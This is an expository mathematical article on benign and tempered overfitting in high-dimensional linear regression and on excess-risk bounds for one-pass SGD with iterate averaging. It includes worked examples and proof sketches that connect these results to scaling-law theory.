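# Benign overfitting and last-iterate error bounds for SGD in linear regression, and the scaling-law theory built on them

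## What problem do these results solve, and in what terms?

Linear regression predicts a number y from a vector of inputs x by a weighted sum, ⟨w, x⟩, and learns the weights w from examples. Its classical theory covers problems with many examples and few weights, but machine learning models often have more weights than examples, and the classical guarantees then fail. In a series of papers between 2020 and 2022, researchers worked out how well linear regression predicts in that case. They first studied weights that fit the training data exactly, then weights learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts them slightly after each example. Variants of SGD are also used to train neural networks. Since 2024, theorists have used the same formulas to derive scaling laws, the power laws that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data.

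Those laws sit badly with textbook statistics. Engineers who train a model with M parameters on N samples usually fit its test error with

R(M, N) = R* + c₁/M^a₁ + c₂/N^a₂,

where R* is the error that no amount of scale removes and the other constants are positive. In this formula a bigger model is always a better one. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, set it beside the usual bound from statistical learning theory:

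R(M, N) = R* + O(1/M^a₁) + O(1/N^a₂) + O(c(M)/N^a₃).

The first two error terms match those in the fitted laws. The approximation error is the gap between the best model of size M and the best possible predictor, and the bias error remains because training has not yet reached that best model. The last term, which the fitted laws lack, is the variance error. It comes from noise in the data, and its numerator c(M) measures the complexity of the model and grows with M. If M grows while N stays fixed, this term should eventually make the error rise again.

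That is not yet a contradiction, because an upper bound can grow while the true error falls. But for ordinary least squares one can compute the variance term exactly, and it does grow. So something about the way people train large models must suppress it. Lin and colleagues prove that in linear regression, a single pass of SGD is enough to do this.

Their proof rests on earlier work. Bartlett, Long and colleagues began this work with *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), which studied weights that fit every noisy label exactly. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied the average of the weights that SGD visits. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) analysed only the final weights, which practitioners normally keep. Lin and colleagues (2024) added model size to the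 analysis, and *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) added repeated passes over the data. *Settling the Burn-in Gap* (Zhao, Li and Gu, 2026) sharpened the 2021 bounds for averages that leave out the early weights.

### The regression problem

An input x is a vector in a Hilbert space, which may have finite dimension d or infinite dimension. The papers call its second-moment matrix H = E[xxᵀ] the covariance, even when the inputs do not have mean zero. H has eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... and eigenvectors v_1, v_2, ..., where λ_i is the mean square of the input's component along v_i. The eigenvalues must have a finite sum, tr(H), so in infinite dimensions they tend to zero.

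Write w* for the weights with the smallest expected squared error on new data. The excess risk of any other w is the extra error it makes, and a short calculation gives

E(y − ⟨w, x⟩)² − E(y − ⟨w*, x⟩)² = Σ λ_i ⟨v_i, w − w*⟩².

An error in the weights therefore raises the excess risk in proportion to the eigenvalue of its direction. An error of 1 along a direction with λ_i = 0.5 adds 0.5 to the excess risk, while the same error along a direction with λ_i = 0.00001 adds only 0.00001. The results below for models with more parameters than data depend on this weighting.

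In the well-specified model, the labels are y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. In a misspecified model, the true relationship between x and y is not linear. For example, suppose x is a single standard Gaussian number and y = x³, with no noise. The best linear fit has slope 3 and leaves the residual x³ − 3x. This residual is uncorrelated with x because the slope is optimal, but it is not independent of x, since x determines it. The upper bounds of Zou and colleagues still hold in such cases, because they only require σ² to satisfy E[(y − ⟨w*, x⟩)² xxᵀ] ≤ σ²H. Their lower bounds require the well-specified model.

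### The algorithm and what it returns

SGD starts from weights w_0, draws a fresh sample (x_t, y_t) at each step t, and updates

w_t = w_(t−1) + γ_t (y_t − ⟨w_(t−1), x_t⟩) x_t.

The bracket is the current prediction error on the new sample, and γ_t is the stepsize, or learning rate (γ when it stays constant). One-pass SGD uses each sample only once, so N samples allow N steps at one sample per step. Because every sample is new, each step follows, on average, the gradient of the true risk. If samples were reused, it would follow the gradient of the training error instead.

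SGD produces a sequence of weights, from which we must form a single predictor. The last iterate is w_N. The iterate average is (1/N) Σ w_t over t = 0, ..., N − 1. The tail average drops the first s of these weights and averages w_s to w_(N−1). In their theorems on tail averaging, Zou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues instead use N for the length of the averaging window alone, so the run takes about s + N steps. Averaging is easier to analyse, but deep learning mostly uses the last iterate with a shrinking stepsize.

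### Bias and variance as two imagined runs

Let e_t = w_t − w* be the error in the weights and ξ_t = y_t − ⟨w*, x_t⟩ the noise in the label. The update becomes

e_t = (I − γ x_t x_tᵀ) e_(t−1) + γ ξ_t x_t.

This recursion is linear in the starting error and the noise, so its result is the sum of the results of two hypothetical runs on the same inputs. In the first run, the labels have no noise and SGD starts from w_0 as usual. The excess risk of this run is the bias error. In the second run, the labels are noisy but SGD starts at w*, so only the noise can move it away from w*. The excess risk of this run is the variance error. Wu and colleagues show that for a well-specified model the cross term averages to zero, so the two errors sum exactly to the excess risk. Under misspecification the cross term can be nonzero, and the upper bound on the excess risk may have to be twice the sum of the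 two errors.

In the first run, the average error along v_i shrinks by a factor of 1 − γλ_i per step. With γ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, a direction with λ_i = 0.01 keeps 0.005% of its initial error, while one with λ_i = 0.0001 keeps 90%. The boundary is near λ = 1/(γN), which is 0.001 here. Directions above it form the head, which SGD has time to learn, and those below it form the tail.

That is only the average, though. The noiseless run is still random because its inputs are, and this randomness adds error. For a single Gaussian input of variance λ and a stepsize with γλ = 0.1, gradient descent on the true risk would multiply the squared error by (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 at each step. SGD multiplies it, on average, by 1 − 2γλ + 3γ²λ² = 0.83, where the 3 comes from the Gaussian fourth moment. The gap grows with the stepsize. Gradient descent is stable up to γλ = 2, but the expected squared error of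 SGD diverges beyond γλ = 2/3.

In the same example, the second run settles at an excess risk of γλσ²/(2 − 3γλ), or about 0.059σ², where fresh noise balances the shrinkage. With a constant stepsize, the last iterate therefore never converges to w*, however many samples arrive, and one has to average the iterates or lower the stepsize.

### The classical rate and where it breaks

It has long been known that with d parameters and many samples, the variance error is about dσ²/N, since each of the d directions contributes roughly σ²/N. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, proved that the iterate average of constant-stepsize SGD attains this rate even when some eigenvalues are arbitrarily small. With γ = 1/(4R²), where R² bounds the size of the inputs, the excess risk is at most 4(σ√d + R‖w_0 − w*‖)²/N. They note that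 no method can improve on the σ²d/N part.

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives an exact version by deriving the risk of the best possible estimator under the worst possible w*. For Gaussian inputs this risk is σ²d/(N − d − 1), and ordinary least squares attains it. With N = 10,000 samples, it is about 0.01σ² for 100 parameters, σ² for 5,000, and 100σ² for 9,900. This confirms the growing variance term described in textbooks. Once d exceeds N, the worst-case risk is infinite for every estimator, because N samples leave some directions unseen and w* can be arbitrarily large along one of them.

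The bound dσ²/N stays finite when d ≥ N, but it is uninformative there because it is at least σ². Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of Σ λ_i⟨v_i, w*⟩², which can easily be less than σ².

Mourtada's result holds for every algorithm, so a better bound requires further assumptions about the problem. If w* has bounded size and most eigenvalues are small, the unseen directions contribute little to the risk, and a bound can depend on the number of directions that matter instead of on d. The papers call these counts effective ranks or effective dimensions. Both conditions matter. Wu and colleagues point out that when all eigenvalues are equal and w* is spread evenly over the directions, SGD with fewer samples than dimensions fails, as expected.

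### The condition on the inputs

The price for such bounds is an assumption about fourth moments, the source of the 3 in the one-dimensional example. Zou and colleagues require a constant α such that

E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] ≤ α tr(HA) H

for every matrix A without negative eigenvalues; the inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues either. To see what this is for, let A be the second-moment matrix of the current error, E[eeᵀ]. Then tr(HA) is the current excess risk, and γ² times the left side is the matrix of squared errors that the random input feeds back into the weights at the next step. The condition caps this at αγ² times the excess risk times H. Label noise feeds in γ²σ²H. So being wrong about w acts, at worst, like extra label noise of variance α times the excess risk, spread over the directions in the same proportions.

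For Gaussian inputs the left side has an exact form. Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging*, use the identity

E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] = 2HAH + tr(HA) H.

Since HAH is never larger than tr(HA)H, the condition holds with α = 3. The lower bounds on SGD's error need a reverse inequality, E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] − HAH ≥ β tr(HA)H. By the same identity, the left side equals HAH + tr(HA)H, so the inequality holds with β = 1. Wu and colleagues give this value, but Zou and colleagues print β = 2 for Gaussians, which is correct in one dimension but fails in two. For example, with H = I and A = diag(1, 0), the left side is diag(2, 1), which is not at least diag(2, 2). The mistake affects a constant in the lower bound but not the rate.

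The condition holds whenever the inputs have bounded kurtosis in every direction, E⟨v, x⟩⁴ ≤ α⟨v, Hv⟩² for all v, which covers sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential tails. It is stronger than the assumption of Bach and Moulines, which is the single case A = I with R² = α tr(H), and Zou and colleagues need the extra strength only for the bias error. The condition can be restrictive for sparse inputs. If x has one nonzero coordinate, chosen uniformly among d and equal to √d, then H = I but α must be at least d, so the bound depends on the dimension again.

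### Power laws and notation

The general theorems hold for any list of eigenvalues, but the scaling laws require both the spectrum and the target to follow power laws. The spectrum has spectral exponent a > 1 when λ_i ≈ i^(−a), where ≈ means equal up to constant factors. The target satisfies the source condition with source exponent b > 1 when λ_i⟨v_i, w*⟩² ≈ i^(−b). A larger b makes the task easier because more of the signal lies in the leading directions.

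Notation varies between papers. The most troublesome difference is that several authors put a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error. Restating their results for the excess risk defined above doubles the constants but leaves the exponents unchanged.

| Quantity | Symbol | Variants in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | N | n in Bach and Moulines and in Mourtada |
| Input dimension | d | equal to M, the number of trainable parameters, unless a model sees only a compressed input |
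| Stepsize | γ | η in Meterez and colleagues |
| Best weights | w* | θ* in Bach and Moulines, β* in Mourtada |
| Covariance | H | Σ in Mourtada |
| Spectral exponent | a | 1 + r in Zou and colleagues and in Wu and colleagues |
| Squared error | no prefactor, as in Lin and colleagues and Mourtada | prefactor 1/2 in Bach and Moulines, Zou, Wu, Meterez, Zhao and their colleagues |

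## When can a linear model fit noisy data exactly and still predict well?

When a linear model has more weights than samples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit every training label exactly, noise included. Gradient descent started at zero converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the N training inputs and y lists their labels. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when ŵ predicts nearly as well as w*, even though it reproduces all the noise in the labels. Besides the few directions that carry most of the signal, the inputs must vary slightly in a very large number of others, many more than there are samples.

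### The theorem

The result uses two ways of counting the eigenvalues that remain after the first k, called effective ranks:

r_k = (Σ_(i>k) λ_i) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (Σ_(i>k) λ_i)² / Σ_(i>k) λ_i²

Both ranks equal m if m equal eigenvalues remain, but when the eigenvalues are unequal, the small ones count for less. For example, the infinite list 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... has r_0 = 2 and R_0 = 3. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

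Let k* be the first k for which r_k ≥ c₀N, where the constant c₀ > 1 depends only on how heavy the tails of the inputs are. Up to constant factors, the variance error of the interpolator is then

σ²(k*/N + N/R_k*).

Bartlett and colleagues prove this formula as a high-probability upper bound and prove a lower bound of the same form on the expected excess risk, so a better analysis could improve only the constants. The formula applies when k* is below a fixed fraction of N. Above that fraction, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

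Their bound on the bias error is, again up to constants,

‖w*‖² λ_1 max(√(r_0/N), r_0/N).

For fixed λ_1 and ‖w*‖, this is small when the total variance, tr(H) = λ_1r_0, is small compared with N.

The theorem makes a stronger assumption about the inputs than the fourth-moment condition of the SGD papers. Once rescaled to variance 1, the components of x along the eigenvectors must be independent and sub-Gaussian (their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's). Bartlett and colleagues point out that independence excludes kernel methods with continuous kernels on low-dimensional inputs, where thousands of features are all functions of the same few numbers.

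### Where the noise goes

Take N = 1,000 samples in d = 1,000,000 dimensions. Let ten eigenvalues equal 1/10 and the other d − 10 equal 1/(d − 10), so that each group has a total variance of 1. For k below 10, r_k lies between 11 and 20. At k = 10 it jumps to 999,990, so k* = 10 and R_k* = 999,990. The variance error is about

σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/999,990) ≈ 0.011σ².

The model fits 1,000 noisy labels exactly, and the noise adds about 1% of its variance σ² to the prediction error. If we had known the ten strong directions in advance, least squares on those alone would have added 0.010σ².

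The part of input i that lies in the 999,990 weak directions, u_i, has squared length about 1. Its inner product with the weak part of any other input has mean square Σ_(j>10) λ_j², which is about 0.000001, so the inner product's typical size is 0.001. The weak parts of different inputs are therefore almost perpendicular.

Suppose label i contains noise ε_i. Adding ε_i u_i to the weights fits this noise by changing the prediction at input i by about ε_i, but it changes the prediction at a new input by only about 0.001ε_i. Because the noise is independent across labels, a thousand such corrections add 1,000 × 0.000001σ² = 0.001σ² to the excess risk. This is the term N/R_k* multiplied by σ². With unequal eigenvalues, the same calculation gives Nσ² Σ_(i>k*) λ_i² / (Σ_(i>k*) λ_i)², which also equals σ²N/R_k*.

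The correction for one training point must also barely change the predictions at the others, which is why the cutoff involves r_k. Bartlett and colleagues show that once r_k ≥ c₀N, the eigenvalues of the N × N matrix of inner products between the u_i are all within a constant factor of each other. In the example, this matrix is close to the identity.

In the ten strong directions, by contrast, the weights are almost what ridge regression would give. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and here the penalty strength would equal the total variance of the weak directions. This effect arises without an explicit penalty because the weak directions can fit whatever the strong ones leave unexplained. Each strong direction contributes the usual σ²/N to the variance error, which gives the term k*/N.

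In the example, the implicit penalty is 1 and Nλ_i is 100 in the strong directions, so the penalty shrinks their weights by about 1%. This adds roughly 0.00001‖w*‖² to the excess risk, whereas the original bias bound gives 0.014‖w*‖². *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) later narrowed this gap for Gaussian inputs. It showed that the bias vanishes, even with a few large eigenvalues, if ‖w*‖² Σ_(i>k) λ_i / N tends to zero for a suitable split k. In the example, this quantity is 0.001‖w*‖².

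The bias still limits how much variance the weak directions can hold. If all million eigenvalues equal 1, the variance error is about 0.001σ², lower than before, but the interpolator recovers only about N/d of w*, or 0.1%. Bartlett and colleagues prove that some w* of any given length is recovered poorly once r_0 exceeds N by more than a logarithmic factor. So the weak directions have to be numerous, but their total variance has to stay small compared with N.

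### Other norms and other inputs

Other training algorithms find other interpolators. Mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can find the one with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p), for any finite p above 1, and the optimiser Adam tends towards the p = ∞ solution in some settings. The minimum-norm interpolator has a simple formula only for p = 2. For other norms, most proofs relied on special properties of Gaussian inputs, including the proof of Koehler and colleagues' theorem, which covers any norm.

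The ℓ_1 norm (p = 1) suits a sparse w*, one with few nonzero weights. But the minimum-ℓ_1 interpolator typically has at most N nonzero weights, so it cannot spread the noise over all d coordinates. With Gaussian inputs of equal variance and a sparse w*, its excess risk is about σ²/ln(d/N), which falls only logarithmically as d grows. For N = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, this is about 0.14σ². *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) recovers this known rate with a geometric proof.

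An exponent slightly above 1 can do much better, because it still favours sparse weights but spreads the noise more widely. For Gaussian inputs, if d = N² and w* has a single nonzero weight, the error comes close to σ²/N, up to logarithmic factors. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) proved sharp bounds for such norms when the inputs have independent, symmetric sub-Gaussian coordinates.

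Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, treat every p above 1, including p = ∞, for independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. Their basic setting resembles the worked example: a few coordinates carry the signal, and m others, each with variance s², absorb the noise. With a fixed number of signal coordinates, overfitting is benign if

s²m^(2/q) ≪ N ≪ m^min(2/q, 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

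The right-hand inequality ignores logarithmic factors. For p = 2, the condition is s²m ≪ N ≪ m, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For p = 1.5, m must be well above N^1.5, and the required power of N grows without limit as p approaches 1.

At p = 1, whether overfitting is benign can depend on the shape of the input distribution. Barzilai and Shamir construct a problem in which every input coordinate is a random sign times a constant, the best weights are all zero, and d is exponentially large in N. For a suitable noise distribution, every minimum-ℓ_1 interpolator has excess risk of at least σ² ln(N)/9 with probability at least 1/5, and this bound grows with N. Overfitting is benign for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance.

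The difference comes from the ℓ_1 norm needed to fit the residuals left by the signal coordinate. With so many random signs, every possible pattern of signs across the N samples appears in some coordinate. The norm needed is then proportional to the largest residual, so the interpolator chooses the signal weight to keep that residual small, and a few extreme labels can distort the weight. For Gaussian inputs, the norm needed is proportional to the square root of the sum of squared residuals, so the interpolator chooses the weight roughly as least squares would.

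For p above 1, even sub-Gaussian tails are unnecessary. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gave a sufficient condition for heavy-tailed inputs with p = 2. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lécué and colleagues, 2026) covers all p between 1 and 2 under moment conditions. For p = 2, it requires a finite fourth moment for the noise and slightly more than four moments for the inputs, whose coordinates must still be independent. So the mechanism of the worked example depends on the spectrum but does not require Gaussian data.

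### Which spectra are benign?

If we return to the Euclidean norm and take λ_i = i^(−2) in infinitely many dimensions, the eigenvalues after the first k sum to about 1/k. The next eigenvalue is about 1/k², so their ratio r_k is about k. The condition r_k ≥ c₀N first holds at k ≈ c₀N, which makes the cutoff k* proportional to N. The excess risk therefore never falls below some positive constant times σ².

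More data do not help, because this spectrum looks the same at every scale. With n samples, only about n directions beyond the nth have appreciable variance compared with the nth, whether n is a thousand or a million, so there are never many more weak directions than samples. Any other power a > 1 gives r_k ≈ k/(a − 1), so the result is the same.

Bartlett and colleagues determine how slow the decay must be. For a fixed spectrum

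λ_i = i^(−a) ln^(−β)(i + 1),

overfitting is benign if and only if a = 1 and β > 1. A slower decay gives the inputs infinite total variance, and a faster one leaves too few weak directions. Even the benign spectra give poor rates. For them r_k grows like k ln k, which makes k* proportional to N/ln N, and the variance error falls only like σ²/ln N. To halve it, one must square the number of samples.

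The conditions are much easier to meet if the dimension is finite and grows with N. For λ_i = i^(−1/2), cut off after d eigenvalues, overfitting is benign when d grows faster than N but more slowly than N². Exponentially decaying eigenvalues also work if each of the d directions receives a small extra variance. Again d must grow faster than N, and the total extra variance must be small compared with N, but not exponentially small in N. Bartlett and colleagues regard data with high but finite dimension as the typical case of benign overfitting, and the infinite-dimensional case as unusual.

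Truncation does not help power laws with a > 1, because k* remains proportional to N at any finite dimension. Scaling-law theory uses these spectra, so at any model size its vanishing errors must come from an algorithm that leaves some of the noise unfitted. Exact interpolation could also give vanishing errors if a shrank towards 1 as N grew, provided that a − 1 shrank more slowly than 1/N, but scaling-law theory keeps a fixed.

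### Tempered overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how their excess risk behaves as N grows. In regression, overfitting is benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For a power-law spectrum, they find that the interpolator's test error, noise included, tends to aσ². The excess risk therefore tends to (a − 1)σ², which is small when a is close to 1. It is a tenth of the noise variance for a = 1.1 and equal to the noise variance for a = 2.

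Their starting point is an approximate formula from statistical physics. It assigns each direction a learnability L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), a number between 0 and 1, and fixes κ by requiring that the L_i sum to N. The test error is then approximately

(σ² + Σ (1 − L_i)² λ_i⟨v_i, w*⟩²) / (1 − Σ L_i²/N).

As N grows, κ tends to zero and the signal term in the numerator vanishes. For λ_i = i^(−a), replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives Σ L_i² = (1 − 1/a) Σ L_i = (1 − 1/a)N. The denominator is therefore 1/a, and the test error is aσ².

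The formula is not rigorous, so the constant is less well supported than the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which shows only that the error stays above some multiple of σ². But when Mallinar and colleagues simulated regression with Gaussian features and exact power-law spectra, the test errors at N = 1,024 were close to aσ² over a range of exponents.

The same formula gives catastrophic overfitting when the eigenvalues fall as fast as i^(−log i), which is faster than any power. The Gaussian kernel has such a spectrum. The Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is smooth, has a power-law spectrum with exponent 1 + 1/D for inputs of dimension D. Its predicted excess risk is σ²/D, so overfitting is milder for high-dimensional inputs but still not benign.

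Mallinar and colleagues consider tempered overfitting the more realistic case, because a real task has a fixed input dimension while the data set can keep growing. Many proofs of benign overfitting instead let the dimension grow with N. The better limit for a particular data set depends on whether its spectrum still has many more weak directions than samples at that N.

Their experiments with neural networks support the tempered picture. They trained image classifiers on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When the networks fitted every label, their test error grew with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as N increased. On a similar task with images of digits, networks trained with early stopping approached zero error despite the flipped labels.

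In a smaller experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to learn a constant function from labels with Gaussian noise. Its test error came close to the noise level early in training, and began to rise once the training error fell below the noise level.

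## What error does one-pass SGD make when its iterates are averaged?

Exact interpolation fails on power-law spectra because it fits all of the noise. One-pass SGD uses each noisy label for a single small step, and later steps partly undo it. With a constant stepsize, fresh noise keeps pushing the weights away from w*, but the pushes point in different directions, so averaging the weights over the run cancels most of them. Zou and colleagues bounded the excess risk of this average from above and below for any list of eigenvalues with a finite sum. For a fixed power law with a > 1, their bound tends to zero as N grows.

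### The upper bound

Besides the fourth-moment and noise conditions given earlier, the theorem needs a stepsize below 1/(α tr H). Let δ_i = ⟨v_i, w_0 − w*⟩ be the initial error along the i-th eigenvector, and let k* be the number of eigenvalues that are at least 1/(γN). (Bartlett and colleagues use the same symbol for a different cutoff.) The excess risk of the iterate average is then at most 4 × (bias part + variance part), where

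bias part = (1/(γN)²) Σ_(i≤k*) δ_i²/λ_i + Σ_(i>k*) λ_i δ_i²

variance part = F (σ² + τ²) / (1 − γα tr H)

F = k*/N + Nγ² Σ_(i>k*) λ_i²

τ² = 2α [ (1/(γN)) Σ_(i≤k*) δ_i² + Σ_(i>k*) λ_i δ_i² ].

For a well-specified model, 2 can replace the 4, because the cross term between the noiseless run and the noise run vanishes.

**The bias part** is, up to a constant, the excess risk that averaged gradient descent on the true risk would have. Along v_i, gradient descent leaves an error of δ_i(1 − γλ_i)^t after t steps, and the average of this over N steps is

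δ_i [1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N] / (γλ_i N).

In the head, the bracket is close to 1, so the average keeps about 1/(γλ_i N) of the initial error δ_i. Squaring the remaining error and multiplying by λ_i gives each term of the head sum. In the tail, γλ_i N is below 1 and SGD has barely moved, so nearly all of the error λ_iδ_i² remains.

Averaging leaves much more of the initial error here than taking the last iterate. With γ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and λ_i = 1, the last iterate of gradient descent would keep about e^(−1054) of its initial error, while the average keeps 0.1%, almost all of it from the first few dozen steps. Tail averaging leaves those steps out to remove most of this error.

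**The factor F** multiplies the label noise. Each head direction contributes 1/N to it, exactly as each parameter does in the classical rate dσ²/N. A tail direction contributes (γNλ_i)²/N, which is smaller. The effective dimension is therefore

NF = k* + (γN)² Σ_(i>k*) λ_i²,

although Zou and colleagues give that name to k* alone. If d is finite and N is so large that every eigenvalue exceeds the cutoff, then k* = d and the classical rate returns. In the other extreme, when d is infinite, F still cannot exceed γ tr H, because a head direction has 1/N ≤ γλ_i and a tail direction has Nγ²λ_i² ≤ γλ_i.

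**The term τ²** is present even when the labels have no noise. Under the fourth-moment condition, an error in w acts like extra label noise with variance proportional to the excess risk, and τ² is, up to a constant, the average of this variance over the run. A head direction starts with excess risk λ_iδ_i² and loses it within about 1/(γλ_i) steps, so its average over N steps is about δ_i²/(γN). A tail direction keeps its excess risk of λ_iδ_i² throughout the run.

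### A worked example

Take λ_i = i^(−2) in infinitely many dimensions, with Gaussian inputs, so that α = 3 and tr H = π²/6 ≈ 1.645. Let γ = 1/(6 tr H) ≈ 0.101, which is half the largest stepsize that the theorem allows, and N = 10,000. Then γN ≈ 1,013, and the head consists of the directions with i² ≤ 1,013. This makes k* = 31 and

F ≈ 0.0031 + 0.0011 = 0.0042.

The model has infinitely many weights, but its effective dimension is 42.

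To compute the bias, we also need a target w*, whose ith coordinate we set to 1/i, and we start SGD at zero. The table shows the resulting quantities and how they change when the stepsize is ten times smaller.

| Quantity | γ = 0.101 | γ = 0.0101 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 1/(γN) | 0.00099 | 0.0099 |
| Head directions k* | 31 | 10 |
| Factor F | 0.0042 | 0.0013 |
| Bias part | 0.00004 | 0.0013 |
| Extra noise τ² | 0.0096 | 0.094 |
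| Inflation 1/(1 − γα tr H) | 2 | 1.05 |
| Bias part + variance part, σ² = 1 | 0.0085 | 0.0028 |
| Bias part + variance part, σ² = 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

With σ² = 1, the smaller stepsize gives the better bound because it keeps 21 more directions out of the head, and including them would add more error from noise than fitting their signal would remove. With σ² = 0.01, the larger stepsize gives the better bound. The stepsize therefore acts as a regularizer, even though the algorithm has no penalty term.

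The bias part falls slowly as N grows. Zhao and colleagues note that it is proportional to N^(−3/2) for this spectrum and target. Under full averaging, it cannot fall faster than N^(−2), however easy the target is.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats the noiseless run and the noise run separately. Let B_t and C_t be the second-moment matrices E[eeᵀ] of the error in the weights after t steps of the noiseless run and of the noise run. The SGD update gives

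B_t = E[(I − γxxᵀ) B_(t−1) (I − γxxᵀ)], starting from B_0 = (w_0 − w*)(w_0 − w*)ᵀ

C_t = E[(I − γxxᵀ) C_(t−1) (I − γxxᵀ)] + γ² E[ξ²xxᵀ], starting from C_0 = 0.

For any matrix A, the expectation E[(I − γxxᵀ)A(I − γxxᵀ)] equals

(I − γH) A (I − γH) + γ²(E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] − HAH).

Gradient descent on the true risk would produce only the first term. The second term comes from the randomness of the inputs, and the fourth-moment condition bounds it by γ²α tr(HA) H.

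**From the average to single steps.** The risk of an average depends on how the errors at different steps correlate. Given the error e_t at step t, the expected error at a later step k is (I − γH)^(k−t) e_t. Summing over all pairs of steps gives

variance error ≤ (2/(γN²)) Σ_t tr[(I − (I − γH)^(N−t)) C_t],

and the bias error obeys the same inequality with B_t in place of C_t. Earlier proofs let the sum over later steps run to infinity, which replaces the inner bracket by the identity matrix. That is harmless in a few dimensions, but here it would count every tail direction in full.

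**A crude ceiling on the noise run.** Set c = γσ²/(1 − γα tr H) and suppose that C_(t−1) ≤ cI, meaning that no eigenvalue of C_(t−1) exceeds c. Then

C_t ≤ c(I − γH)² + γ²(αc tr H + σ²)H ≤ cI.

The last step uses (I − γH)² ≤ I − γH and γ(αc tr H + σ²) = c. Since C_0 = 0, the upper bound holds at every step.

Using this ceiling directly gives a variance bound with the tail term γ Σ_(i>k*) λ_i, where F has Nγ² Σ_(i>k*) λ_i². In the earlier example with ten strong directions, 999,990 weak ones and N = 1,000, the stepsize 1/(6 tr H) is 1/12. The crude tail term is then 0.083 and does not shrink as N grows, while the correct one is 0.000007.

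**Feeding the ceiling back.** The ceiling is poor in the tail because the noise run starts at w* and takes a long time to drift along a direction with a small eigenvalue. So Zou and colleagues apply it only where it does little harm, inside the term for the random inputs. That leaves

C_t ≤ (I − γH) C_(t−1) (I − γH) + γ² [σ²/(1 − γα tr H)] H.

This is the recursion for gradient descent with slightly noisier labels, and one can solve it direction by direction. The result is C_t ≤ c[I − (I − γH)^t]. Along v_i the mean squared error is now at most cγλ_i t, which is tiny for small λ_i. Substituting this into the formula for the average gives

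variance error ≤ [2σ²/(N(1 − γα tr H))] Σ_i [1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N]².

The quantity 1 − (1 − γλ_i)^N is at most 1 and at most γNλ_i. These bounds are equal at λ_i = 1/(γN), which gives the cutoff. Replacing the quantity with 1 for eigenvalues above the cutoff and with γNλ_i for those below it turns the sum into NF.

**The noiseless run.** The same trick does not work directly on B_t. The noise run builds up from zero towards a ceiling, but the noiseless run starts large and shrinks, so a ceiling on it would only reproduce the initial error. Zou and colleagues therefore switch to the running sum S_t = B_0 + ... + B_(t−1), which does grow. It satisfies

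S_t = E[(I − γxxᵀ) S_(t−1) (I − γxxᵀ)] + B_0,

the recursion of the noise run with B_0 in place of the label noise. And the sum is all one needs, because

bias error ≤ (2/(γN²)) tr[(I − (I − γH)^N) S_N].

The argument then repeats the earlier steps. It proves a crude bound on S_N, then substitutes that bound into the recursion to get a refined one. The refined bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the sum that gradient descent would produce, and it becomes the bias part of the theorem. The second comes from the random inputs. It has the same form as the noise run's error, so it is included in the variance part as τ²F, even though this run has no label noise.

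### The same bounds with plain linear algebra

Zou and colleagues work with operators that turn matrices into matrices, which makes their proof hard to read and to modify. Meterez and colleagues noticed that most of this machinery is unnecessary. The excess risk depends only on the mean squared error along each eigenvector, m_(t,i) = E⟨v_i, e_t⟩², and not on how errors along different eigenvectors correlate. For Gaussian inputs these numbers obey a recursion of their own:

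m_(t+1,i) = (1 − 2γλ_i + 2γ²λ_i²) m_(t,i) + γ²λ_i (Σ_j λ_j m_(t,j) + σ²).

The sum over j is the current excess risk, and directions affect one another only through this sum. With a single direction, the recursion reduces to the earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example.

In vector form, each step multiplies the list of squared errors by the sum of a diagonal matrix and γ²λλᵀ, where λ is the list of eigenvalues. Since λλᵀ has rank one, the Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix gives a short proof that the stationary errors are again at most the ceiling c in every direction. Substituting this bound into the recursion gives the refined bound on the noise run.

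The noiseless run becomes simpler still. Let s_t be the expected squared distance to w* after t steps, which is the sum of the m_(t,i), and let r_t be the excess risk. Adding the recursion over all directions gives

s_(t+1) ≤ s_t − γ(1 − γα tr H) r_t.

Each step thus reduces the squared distance by at least a fixed multiple of the excess risk at that step. The squared distance cannot become negative, so the excess risks over the whole noiseless run add up to at most s_0/(γ(1 − γα tr H)), however long the run. When most of the initial error is in the head, multiplying this total by α and dividing by N gives roughly the τ² of the theorem.

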